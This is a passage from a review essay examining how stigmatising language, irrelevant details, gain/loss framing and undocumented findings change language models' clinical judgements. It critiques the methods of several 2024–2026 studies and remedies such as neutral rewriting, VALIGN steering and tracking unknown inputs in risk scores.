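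The comparison is uneven, though, because changing a patient's race alters a word or two, while 21 replacements rewrite most of the note. Comparing one phrase with one demographic detail would be fairer. Even if stated race has only small effects, the models could still be unfair to some groups, since clinicians may write about those groups more harshly. For instance, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, found that notes about patients with sickle cell disease have higher odds of containing a negative descriptor than notes about other Black patients.

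### Whether only the wording changed

Huang and colleagues' replacements left the vital signs and laboratory results identical, but the paper's six example pairs of phrases show that other content changed along with the subjective framing. The paper nevertheless states that only the framing changed and that all objective clinical parameters stayed identical.

| Kind | Neutral note | Stigmatising note | Change in content |
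|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | None |
| Doubt | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "poor effort with range of motion testing" | Pain no longer explains the limited movement |
| Blame | Could not take his diuretics consistently "due to difficulties getting to the pharmacy" | "intermittently noncompliant" because of "'trouble' getting to the pharmacy" | Almost none, but the quotation marks make the reason sound like an excuse |
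| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | The overuse is more frequent, and the supply runs out |
| Maligning | "about 8–10 pain crises per year", which typically require opioids | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | The number of crises and the reason for the visits are gone |
| Maligning | "believes he may have fibromyalgia" after his own research | "has decided he has fibromyalgia" after a Google search | A suspicion has become a conviction |

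"Narcotic dependent" is the most troublesome of these phrases. In both versions the patient takes a high dose of oxycodone every day, so he will be physically dependent on it. But a reader may well take the phrase to mean that he is addicted, and without the count of crises, nothing explains why he keeps coming to the emergency department.

The full notes contain more such changes. In the neutral version, the sickle cell patient missed an appointment because he has to wheel himself three blocks uphill from the bus stop, and he could not get his last refill of hydroxyurea, a drug that prevents attacks. The stigmatising version still mentions the three blocks, but not as the reason for the missed appointment, and it calls him "poorly compliant" with the drug. The fibromyalgia patient hopes that a drug will let him exercise in the neutral version, but refuses to exercise unless he gets it in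 the stigmatising one.

Some of the neutral notes also favour the patient. The fibromyalgia note describes the patient as "understandably frustrated" that he has no diagnosis, which invites sympathy. Part of the gap between the two versions may therefore come from sympathetic wording in the neutral one. In the stigmatising version of the cirrhosis note, the patient is "irritable" and "uncooperative" with the neurological examination. This change could be a reason for more care, because both can be signs that a failing liver is affecting the brain.

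The dose response doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of content, because more replacements change more of both. The single-phrase result has the same problem, because the phrase could be one that adds content, such as "narcotic dependent", or one that mainly changes the wording, such as "insisting".

The results for doubt are the best evidence that wording alone matters, because many of the doubt phrases leave the reported facts unchanged. For example, "His symptoms have not improved" becomes "He claims that his symptoms have not improved". Doubt also lowered the treatment scores the most. A stricter experiment would keep only pairs that report the same facts and have clinicians confirm that both versions call for the same treatment, as the physicians did in *Sense and Sensitivity*.

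Even "claims" carries some information, however, because it implies that a clinician who met the patient was not convinced. A model may treat this as expert testimony. *ROUNDS* (2026) indirectly supports this reading. Models received all the evidence on a case and then the same wrong diagnosis, suggested by either a clinician or a layperson. The clinician's suggestion lowered accuracy more in every model and on every dataset. On one set of exam questions, average accuracy was 29.8% after the clinician's suggestion and 51.5% after the layperson's.

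In the stigmatising notes, the word "claims" usually casts doubt on the patient's account without any observation to support it. A model that recommends less treatment on that basis is relying on an opinion it cannot check, and if the clinician who wrote the note was prejudiced, the model passes the prejudice on. Deferring to the clinician's doubt would be reasonable if it rested on something the clinician had seen.

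### Whether less treatment is worse care

Huang and colleagues give higher treatment scores to care that is more comprehensive or more responsive to the patient's preferences. For three of the four patients, the score counts how many of the patient's two requests the model grants. The man with the painful knee asks for an MRI scan and a consultation with a surgeon, and the model scores 50 points for granting either and 100 for both. The patient with cirrhosis wants a hospital stay to drain fluid and an assessment for a liver transplant, and the patient with fibromyalgia wants a drug and help with workplace adjustments. For these three patients, the experiment therefore shows that models grant fewer requests when the note makes the patient sound demanding or unreliable.

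Whether that harms the patient depends on the request. The case for the liver transplant assessment is strong. The blood results are the same in both versions and give a score of about 16 on MELD, a standard measure of the severity of liver disease. Doctors commonly consider an assessment from 15 upwards, so withholding it because of the note's tone is a serious mistake. An immediate MRI for the knee is more debatable, since doctors usually start with an X-ray and neither version mentions one.

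For the sickle cell patient, 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid that can suppress breathing, gets the top score. The safe dose depends on how much opioid he already takes. He "takes" a high daily dose in the neutral version and "reportedly takes" it in the stigmatising one, and a doctor who doubted the report might sensibly start with less. In both versions he is asleep, though easy to rouse, and is not keeping his oxygen mask on. A fall from 100 to 50 points could therefore reflect caution. The average score counts a fall from 50 to 0 equally, although that fall is much harder to defend because it means giving a man in extreme pain only ketorolac, a painkiller in the same family as ibuprofen.

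The results of *Sense and Sensitivity* suggest that a model may offer the patient too much when the note is neutral. If so, stigmatising language that makes it offer less may bring it closer to the right answer, though for a bad reason.

*Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gave 366 medical students either a neutral or a stigmatising account of a patient in opioid withdrawal, then scored each student's choice of treatment by how well it would work. Students who read the stigmatising account chose less effective treatment, but the effect was small. The version they read accounted for 1.3% of the variation in scores, and the groups differed by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The same scoring would suit tests on language models because it would separate justified restraint from neglect.

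### Longer reasoning and neutral rewriting

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most strongly affected model for each condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. In the first, the model reasoned at length before deciding. In the second, it rewrote the note in neutral language and based its decision on the rewrite.

Longer reasoning reduced the effect on treatment but did not remove it. It helped less as notes contained more stigmatising phrases, and it hardly helped Gemini in the cirrhosis case when they contained the most. A hospital that lets its model reason at length would probably see smaller shifts than those in the main runs, at least for notes with few such phrases. But reasoning does not always prevent bias. Sorich (2026) evaluated 36,000 clinical vignettes and found that two earlier reasoning models,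 o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, frequently perpetuated racial and gender stereotypes.

Rewriting worked less well than reasoning, and neither improved the attitude scores much. The rewriting instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result to models having trouble identifying stigmatising language even though it influences them. In the 2018 study, by contrast, many participants could identify the language, but it still influenced the group.

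Research on detection supports this explanation only in part. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3-8B to find stigmatising terms about addiction in intensive-care notes (*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*). They measured its performance by F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The model scored 0.89 with guidelines in the prompt and 0.97 after further training on labelled notes (fine-tuning). On notes where a term's meaning depended on context, such as a "junky" cough, it scored 0.69 with guidelines and 0.90 after fine-tuning.

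*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) showed that the set-up greatly affects which notes a similar Llama model flags. Without examples, the model caught only 15% to 18% of stigmatising notes. With six examples in the prompt and at the lowest temperature, it caught 94% but also flagged 53% of the neutral notes. Fine-tuned detectors also do worse on notes from other hospitals and specialties, and a word with a plain clinical meaning in one specialty can be an insult in another. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026), the best detector scored 0.96 on childbirth notes from one hospital system, but the detectors' scores fell below 0.70 on notes from another hospital and other specialties.

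If small models can find much of this language with suitable guidance, the much larger models in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which were given definitions, should have recognised at least the blunter phrases. A second explanation, which the paper does not consider, is that rewriting cannot restore information the stigmatising note lacks. A faultless rewrite of "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" might be "takes opioids daily and often visits the emergency department". It could not mention 8 to 10 pain crises a year, because the model has never seen that figure and must not invent it. Similarly, a polite rewrite of "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" would still report frequent overuse.

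If the stigmatising and neutral notes differed only in wording, a good rewrite of the stigmatising note would closely match the neutral one, and the treatment scores should largely recover. They did not, which may mean that the rewrites were poor, that the notes also differed in content, or both. Clinicians could test this by rewriting the stigmatising notes under the same rules. If the models still recommended less treatment than for the neutral notes, the likely cause would be missing or altered facts.

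Singh and colleagues' experiment with patients' voices supports the same conclusion, since rewriting helped and missing facts were not the main problem. But rewriting can also introduce errors. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examines the mistakes that GPT-3.5, an older model, made when it put 63 psychiatric notes into non-judgemental language. A clinic that rewrites its notes automatically would therefore need to keep the originals accessible. When a patient's missed appointment looks like carelessness in the record, asking him why he missed it and recording the answer is more useful than rewording the note.

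## Irrelevant details and gain or loss wording in numerical risk ratings

Case records also contain details with no bearing on the risk, such as a psychiatric patient's taste in music. A probability can be written as either the chance that things will go well or the chance that they won't. Neither the irrelevant details nor this choice of wording should change a risk judgement. Several experiments tested whether they do. Some asked models for a score or a level of risk, which can reveal smaller changes than a choice of treatment.

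### Eye colour and exercise in psychiatric profiles

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score the risk that 50 invented psychiatric patients would need hospital admission. The team drew the patients' features from conditional probabilities, which prevented most implausible combinations, such as a retired 19-year-old. Each profile started with 15 features that the team considered clinically relevant, including age, diagnosis, hours of sleep, loss of interest and the result on a standard depression scale, as well as race, gender and sexual orientation.

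The team then added 50 features it considered clinically insignificant, in ten random batches of five. The features ranged from eye colour, birthday month and a preference for Spotify or Apple Music to exercise, relationship status and voting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini scored all 11 versions of every profile five times with each of four prompts, producing 44,000 scores.

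The neutral prompt only requested a score. The others told the model to reason from cause and effect (logical), consider the personal consequences for the patient (human impact) or act as a clinical expert (clinical judgement). On average, scores were least stable with the logical prompt and most stable with the clinical one. Panda and colleagues suspect the logical prompt did badly because it made the model put a number on every feature. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clinical prompt also required the features' contributions to add up exactly.

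The measure of instability was the absolute difference between two means of five scores, one for the profile with added details and one for the original:

$$\Delta = |\bar{r}_{\text{added}} - \bar{r}_{\text{original}}|$$

Instability grew significantly with the number of added details in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or in 8 by the paper's own stricter threshold for multiple tests. It grew with every prompt in GPT-4o mini but with only one prompt in Gemini. The paper tabulates p-values for these trends but shows the size of the changes only in charts. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the added details significantly increased both the mean risk and the variability of the scores in all models and with all prompts. $\Delta$ also cannot show that the models rated patients at higher risk, because it ignores the sign and counts a fall of 5 points the same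 as a rise of 5.

Run-to-run variation also inflates $\Delta$. If a model's scores for one unchanged text scatter around their mean in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value is

$$E[\Delta] = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.5\,\sigma$$

The first square root comes from subtracting two means of five scores, and the second converts a standard deviation into an average distance. A model whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points would therefore show an instability of about 2 points even if the profile were unchanged.

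One of the paper's main findings is that the first five details caused the largest jump in instability, and Panda and colleagues conclude that even a little irrelevant information can unsettle a model. But $\Delta$ is zero for the original profile because the formula compares that profile's mean with itself. Run-to-run variation first affects $\Delta$ when the first five details are added, so $\Delta$ would rise at that point even if the details had no effect. Scoring the original profile another five times would have shown how large a rise this variation produces on its own. The further growth between 5 and 50 details is better evidence that the details have an effect, since constant noise would not produce it.

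Some of the 50 features are also more relevant than eye colour. A psychiatrist may want to know whether a depressed patient has a partner, exercises or skips breakfast, because isolation and the loss of routine affect how safely someone can stay at home. The original profiles mentioned neither suicidal thoughts nor earlier hospital stays, which usually weigh heavily in a decision to admit someone, so a careful reader might also rely on relationship status. The random batches mixed such details with irrelevant ones like birthday month, and the results do not separate the two. The experiment also had no positive control.

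The models' explanations suggest that at least some of the models did use irrelevant details. They subtracted 0.2 from the risk score for liking vegetables and 0.1 for picking up litter, which one reply attributed to "healthy lifestyle choices". They added 0.5 for having a driving licence, described as a "potential barrier to accessing care", although a licence makes it easier to get to a clinic. Panda and colleagues note that such a list may not reflect what changed the score. A model that has to itemise its score may invent a contribution for every line of the profile.

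### Lives saved and lives lost

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard demonstration of the effect of gain and loss wording in 1981. They asked two groups to choose between responses to a disease that threatens 600 people. The first group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. The second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option, although its outcome was the same as that of the first group's certain option.

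In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models four problems of this type, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. All six models chose the safe option less often with loss wording than with gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (97% with gain wording, 70% with loss wording) to 79 points for Llama 4 Maverick (84% and 5%).

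In a second condition, the models could first read up to two, three or four of seven cards about such things as the options' cost, timing and reliability. Six models were tested at each of the three limits, and the gap between gain and loss wording shrank in 17 of the 18 combinations, but it fell clearly within the researchers' 10-point tolerance in only two. The reduction is also hard to interpret, because most of the added details counted against the gamble and so gave the models a reason to avoid it under either wording.

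With cards, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak problem. When Chandramouli and Gernand left it out, the two models' gaps were at most 3 points. They point out that the two outbreak texts may not be exactly equivalent. "200 people are saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 are saved, which "400 people will die" rules out. The models may also have recognised the outbreak as a textbook problem.

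Preferring the safe option is not a mistake in any of these problems. They show that wording affects what a model chooses, but they don't require the model to estimate how large the risk is.

### A 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of no success

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked for advice and a risk rating together in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. In one of their 240 scenarios, someone is considering putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The second statement follows from the first by subtraction, so the two are equivalent in a way that the outbreak texts may not be.

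The scenarios came in equal numbers from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted them, and the researchers selected and revised them. Each scenario appeared in four versions, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5, all at temperature 0.

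The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of comparisons, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording therefore made the advice less favourable in at least 92% of the changes, whereas typing errors and colourful language moved advice on home management in both directions in Gourabathina and colleagues' experiment.

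Loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.285 points on average. The rise was 0.535 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%. Confidence rose by 0.35 on average, but it rose by 0.79 at a 20% chance of success and fell by 0.14 at 80%. The models may be reacting to the stated number and the outcome next to it. "An 80% chance that it will not work" puts a large number beside failure, which may prompt a more confident "no" than "a 20% chance that it will work".

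GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63.3% of comparisons, and the other six models changed theirs in 21.6% to 33.4%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason at length before they answer, changed theirs in 33.4% and 32.6%. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a study of 20 models in which gain and loss wording had little effect on reasoning models' choices between gambles, but it evidently does affect their advice.

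Run-to-run variation explains little of the difference in answers between wordings. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in everyday language and ran three of the models three times on each version. Answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons within the same wording and 34.3% of comparisons between different wordings.

The risk rating should not have changed with the wording, because a person's worry does not make the startup any riskier. A change in the recommendation is easier to justify. A person who mentions the chance of failure may be worried, and it can be sensible to advise a worried person more cautiously. The scenarios also leave out the size of the possible gain and loss, so most have no correct recommendation and small influences can change what a model recommends.

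The best remedy was to state both probabilities in one sentence of the prompt. This reduced the share of comparisons in which the recommendation changed from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as between identical runs, and removed the shift in the risk rating. Telling the model to ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively reduced the share only to 22.8%. Stating both figures makes the advice more consistent, though not necessarily better, and it works only where a record gives a probability.

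Wording had a much smaller effect when the models had evidence to read. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked questions in opposite wordings, such as whether a treatment works or does not work. Other questions covered safety, cost and other people's experience. Two answers drew the same conclusion from the evidence in 72.0% of pairs when the questions had opposite wording, and in 76.2% when they had the same wording.

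That gap of about 4 points may understate the effect. Answers to the same question already disagreed almost a quarter of the time, and under Bellibatlu and colleagues' formula, even a sizeable shift in probability adds only its square to the flip rate. Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive question, so they did not measure how stable the answers to the negative one were. The gap grew to almost 8 points in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view over four messages.

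### Small shifts near a cut-off

Because the ratings are whole numbers, an average rise of 0.285 on the five-point scale means that some ratings rose by at least a full point. For example, 28 or 29 ratings in 100 could have risen by one point while the rest stayed the same. Whether such rises matter depends on how the ratings are used. If a clinic calls back everyone with a rating of 4 or more, a one-point rise changes what happens to the patient only if it is from 3 to 4.

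Many medical scores group patients into risk categories by their point totals. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) explains that the HEART score for chest pain puts patients with 0 to 3 points at low risk, 4 to 6 at moderate risk and 7 or more at high risk. One extra point moves a patient with 3 points from low to moderate risk, but a patient with 4 points stays at moderate risk.

For a group of patients, the effect depends on how many of them are close to the cut-off. Suppose that a model scores 1,000 patients from 0 to 100, that the scores form a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that loss wording adds 3 points to every score. If patients need 50 points for an urgent appointment, everyone between 47 and 50 now gets one, which is 118 people. If they need 80 points, only the patients between 77 and 80 are affected, and there are 2 of them. In general,

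$$\text{share of patients who change category} \approx \delta \times f(c)$$

where $\delta$ is the shift in the score and $f(c)$ is the share of patients per point of the scale at the cut-off $c$. In the first case this gives 3 × 0.04, or 12%.

A clinic therefore cannot work out how many of its patients wording would affect from an experiment's average shift alone. It has to count how many of its own scores lie within that distance of the cut-off, and it could have a clinician read those cases. The formula also shows why wording changes the most decisions when the cut-off is in the middle of the distribution, which is common when a service has room for about half of the people referred to it.

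### Values, time and vividness

When a model chooses between two options, its most likely answer changes only when that answer's probability falls below one half. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such choices and recorded both the changes in answer and the underlying shifts in probability. They collected 24,070 cases from four fields: moral dilemmas, medical triage, United States Supreme Court cases, and conflicts between roles such as judge and friend.

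Language models rewrote the cases in three ways. In the first, the description of the situation stressed one value, such as security or tradition, without naming it. In the second, the options stressed consequences either "right now" or "in the long run". The third made one option more vivid, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The table shows the flip rates in per cent for three small open models, with the rates for paraphrases without any framing in brackets.

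| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value stressed | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time stressed | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vivid wording | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Stressing a value raised the flip rate 15 to 26 percentage points above the rate for paraphrasing alone, and stressing time raised it 7 to 18 points. Vivid wording, the closest of the three to an emotional story, did not raise it. The paper's headline flip rate of 28.6% is Llama's average over the three kinds of rewriting, and it includes flips that paraphrasing alone would cause. Most of Llama's paraphrase flips were borderline cases in which the probability moved only a little but crossed the halfway mark. The other two models' paraphrase flips usually involved larger shifts.

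The design also raises the flip rates. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option a model preferred, then worded the case against that option. In the versions about time, for example, they used short-term wording for the rejected option and long-term wording for the preferred one. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to what ordinary differences between writers would produce.

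The rewriting instructions prohibited new facts, risks and outcomes. GPT-4.1-mini then graded every version from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved the facts, and the team discarded versions that scored below 3 or had them rewritten. A version could score 3 with one or two minor details added or missing. The average grade was 4.4 for versions that stressed a value and 4.9 for the other two kinds. Three human annotators gave similar grades to a sample.

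The paper's examples suggest that this check was too lenient, because two reworded versions got full marks despite changes in content. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". The version that stresses security describes "a certain and absolute future disaster", presents the sacrifice as the only way to stop it, and omits the child's family. In the other example, money for a community's "immediate needs" becomes money for its "enduring needs", which is a different policy.

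The problem is most serious in medical triage. If "immediately" is added to one patient's treatment, the model may infer that this patient is more urgent. Stressing time had by far its largest effect in triage, with flip rates of 55% to 79%. In a separate test of two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were above 60% on one set of triage cases. Some of these flips may be reasonable responses to what looks like new information.

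### Steering a model back to its values

Hwang and colleagues' remedy, VALIGN, is based on the idea that people with settled values are harder to sway. It alters the model's internal calculations while the model reads a case, without retraining it. At each stage of these calculations, a long list of numbers called the hidden state represents what the model has read so far. VALIGN makes its change about two thirds of the way through these stages.

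First, the researchers ask the model which values it bases its decisions on, and they extract a direction $w$ from the hidden state at that moment. Next, they compare the hidden states for framed and unframed versions of many cases and find the four directions, $v_1$ to $v_4$, in which time and vividness change them most. When the model later reads a new case, an instruction tells it to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull. The software then adds the value direction to the hidden state $h$ and removes the four framing directions:

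$$h^* = h + \alpha w, \qquad h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4} (h^* \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the push towards the model's values. If the hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and framing acted only on the first, the removal would leave (0, 4).

The next table gives flip rates in per cent, averaged over the three kinds of rewriting. The middle column shows the effect of a general instruction to rely on the model's values, with no change to the hidden state.

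| Model | No remedy | Instruction alone | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 | 22.0 | 21.1 |

The full method clearly helps Llama. In Qwen the instruction accounts for almost all of the improvement, and in Mistral neither does much. Hwang and colleagues also report that asking the models to judge objectively raised the flip rate to between 51% and 53%, and that asking for reasoning before a decision raised it to 58% in Qwen. Two unrelated answers to a two-way question would differ about half the time. The appendix explains that these prompts also changed the models' answers to the original cases, so the figures are weak evidence about framing. The result for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, is also puzzling because its flip rate started at 86.1%, three times that of the small Llama and far above what random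 answers would give. VALIGN cut it to 38.2%.

More consistent answers were not always more accurate. In the triage cases, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points compared with the framed cases, but was still only 46% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two patients. In the role conflicts, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 points but lowered Llama's by up to 14.3 and Mistral's by up to 18.8. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model's own values may conflict with the norms used to define the correct answer.

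Removing the directions linked to time could also make a model less responsive to real urgency. The triage results don't show this, but models that perform near chance have little skill to lose. A positive control would settle the question by changing a patient's condition from stable to critical and checking that the model's decision can still change when VALIGN is applied. VALIGN also requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies do not offer for models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Anyone can write both probabilities into a record without that access.

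## Undocumented findings in clinical risk scores

A case record can also leave out a finding that matters. Clinical risk scores are well suited to studying such gaps because anyone can use their fixed formulas to work out whether a missing finding could change the result. General predictions, such as whether a patient will die in hospital, don't follow a fixed formula.

### How points become a risk category

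The HEART score for chest pain is named after its five elements: history, ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Each element gives 0, 1 or 2 points. For example, patients get 2 points for being 65 or over and 2 for a troponin level at least three times the normal limit.

The three categories based on the total differ greatly in risk. According to *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*, within six weeks an average of 0.9% of patients with 0 to 3 points had a heart attack, had a blocked heart artery opened or bypassed, or died. The figure was 12% for patients with 4 to 6 points and 65% for those with 7 or more. Doctors can therefore consider sending patients with 0 to 3 points home.

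### Why "not mentioned" differs from "absent"

If a note says "no coughing up of blood", someone has probably checked. If it doesn't mention blood, perhaps the patient didn't cough any up, nobody asked, or the doctor asked but didn't write down the answer. A risk score still needs a number for that finding, and the usual choice is zero.

The convention of treating an unrecorded finding as absent is older than language models. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* used records from urgent primary care and presumed that a high-risk symptom was absent if the doctor had not recorded it. The scoring table in *URGENT 1.5* gives 0 points for "No risk factors known", which fits both patients without risk factors and patients who were never asked about them. Researchers working from old records can't question the patients, so they need some such rule.

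*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) later applied this convention to language models. In this widely used test, models calculate 55 medical scores and values from patient notes, and findings that a note does not mention are treated as absent or normal. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had a newer model recalculate the answers and abstain when a note did not support an answer. Of the 887 recalculated answers on which repeated runs agreed, 66 were abstentions. Ye and colleagues argue that such tests should give models credit for abstaining.

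Developers also use tests like this for training, and a model rewarded for treating undocumented findings as absent may learn to do so. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, using the recalculated answers as rewards for one and the original answers for the other. The first matched physicians on 52% of 50 disputed cases, and the second on 38%. The original answers contained many kinds of error, so the experiment does not show how much of this difference came from treating undocumented findings as absent.

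Software can also turn a missing entry into a zero by accident. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found "liver disease" misspelled in the test's code for a chronic illness score, so every patient with liver disease got no points for it.

### Working out which gaps matter

In *Unknown is not normal*, the Chilean emergency physician Nicolás Vera Zúñiga tests a method that keeps "unknown" separate from "absent". A language model reads the note and marks every input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence for anything it does not mark as unknown. Ordinary program code then calculates the lowest and highest totals that are still possible. For a score that adds points, these are

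$$S_{\min} = \text{documented points}, \qquad S_{\max} = S_{\min} + \text{most points the unknown inputs could add}$$

If every possible total falls in the same category, the program reports that category. Otherwise, it asks the clinician about an input that could change the category, then recalculates with the answer.

If a patient has 2 documented HEART points and an unknown troponin result, the total may be 2, 3 or 4, because troponin can add 0, 1 or 2 points. Totals of 2 and 3 mean low risk and a total of 4 means moderate risk, so the program has to request the result. It doesn't need the result for a patient with 0 documented points, whose total of 0 to 2 means low risk, or for a patient with 4, whose total of 4 to 6 means moderate risk. With 5 documented points, the program has to request the result because the total could reach 7, which means high risk.

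When several inputs are missing, finding one can make the others unnecessary. Suppose a patient has 1 documented point and the ECG and troponin results are both unknown. The total could be between 1 and 5. If the troponin turns out to be normal, the total must be between 1 and 3, and the ECG can no longer change the category.

The method only establishes the score's category, which isn't always enough to decide what the patient needs. A patient with a very high troponin and no other points has a HEART score of 2 and counts as low risk, although the troponin may indicate a heart attack. Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2024), in *Are medical history data fit for risk stratification of patients*, treated a sufficiently high troponin as a reason for hospital care whatever the score. A doctor would therefore want the troponin result even when the program doesn't need it to determine the category.

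### A test on 1,200 invented emergencies

Vera Zúñiga compared this method with four alternatives on 1,200 invented emergency patients, 200 for each of six calculators. Besides HEART, the calculators were CURB-65 for pneumonia, qSOFA for suspected sepsis, PERC and Wells for blood clots in the lungs, and Cockcroft-Gault, which estimates kidney function to help doctors set drug doses. A program left each finding out of the record with 30% probability, then redrew cases until half had a category that the record did not determine. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes.

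Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, extracted the findings for every method except the agent. The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, and it read the note directly. It had a list of the inputs and could question the clinician, run the calculator, give an answer or declare that the case could not be decided. The clinician was a program that answered from the patient's hidden data. All results in the table are percentages except the number of questions.

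| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Irrelevant questions | Answered too early | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every gap | 99.4 | 1.78 | 48.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask only about gaps that matter | 99.4 | 0.92 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| The same, and confirm doubtful readings | 99.7 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent | 99.6 | 0.99 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Treat missing findings as normal | 91.2 | 0.21 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 8.5 |

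Treating missing findings as normal put 8.5% of patients in a category that was too low. Almost all of this method's errors were under-triage. In scores that add points for abnormal findings, a normal finding adds none, so the method gives the lowest total still possible and any error underestimates the patient's risk.

The method answered too early in 40% of cases, yet nearly four in five of those answers were right because most findings are absent in most patients. For example, only 3% of the invented PERC patients had coughed up blood. A hospital that checked only the method's accuracy might find it acceptable.

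Treating missing findings as normal became less accurate as records became less complete. In a further test with error-free extraction of the documented findings, Vera Zúñiga varied the share of findings left out and weighted the results to reflect how often such gaps leave the risk category undetermined. The convention gave the correct category in 96.4% of cases when 10% of findings were missing, 89.9% when 30% were missing and 82.4% when half were. Asking only about the gaps that mattered kept accuracy above 99% throughout, but the number of questions rose from 0.33 to 2.16 per case.

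Real clinicians don't always know the answer, so in another version the simulated clinician could not answer 10% of the questions and answered 5% wrongly. The method that tracks unknowns then got 87.0% of cases right, slightly fewer than the convention's 88.0%, because abstaining counted as an error. When the program could not determine the category, Vera Zúñiga assigned the highest one still possible. This kept under-triage at 0.3%, compared with 8.4% for the convention, but put about one patient in ten in too high a category. In a crowded emergency department, those patients would take up beds and tests that others need.

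The figure of 8.5% may be too high for real notes, because the program left findings out at random. Doctors are probably more likely to record a symptom that is present than one that is absent. Suppose that 20% of patients have a symptom, and that doctors record it in 90% of those patients but record its absence in only half of the others. If a patient's note doesn't mention the symptom, the probability that the patient has it is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.40), or about 5%. If doctors left it out at random, the probability would still be 20%. The convention does less harm when an omission makes the symptom less likely, but how much less depends on doctors' recording habits, which the experiment did not model.

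The notes were also tidier than real ones, and a Claude model both wrote and read them. A small comparison with notes by another company's model suggested that using Claude for both raised accuracy by about 3 points. Vera Zúñiga, the paper's only author, was also the only person who reviewed how the scores were interpreted and how common each finding should be. The difference in under-triage is still convincing as a result about the convention, because it follows largely from the arithmetic, but its size in a real hospital is unknown.

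### Where the error comes from

The language model caused very little of the under-triage, which comes mainly from the convention that a system's designers choose for missing findings. When Vera Zúñiga replaced the model with an error-free list of the documented findings, the convention still under-triaged 8.2% of patients. Haiku did sometimes mark an unmentioned finding as absent, but only about once in 45 cases.

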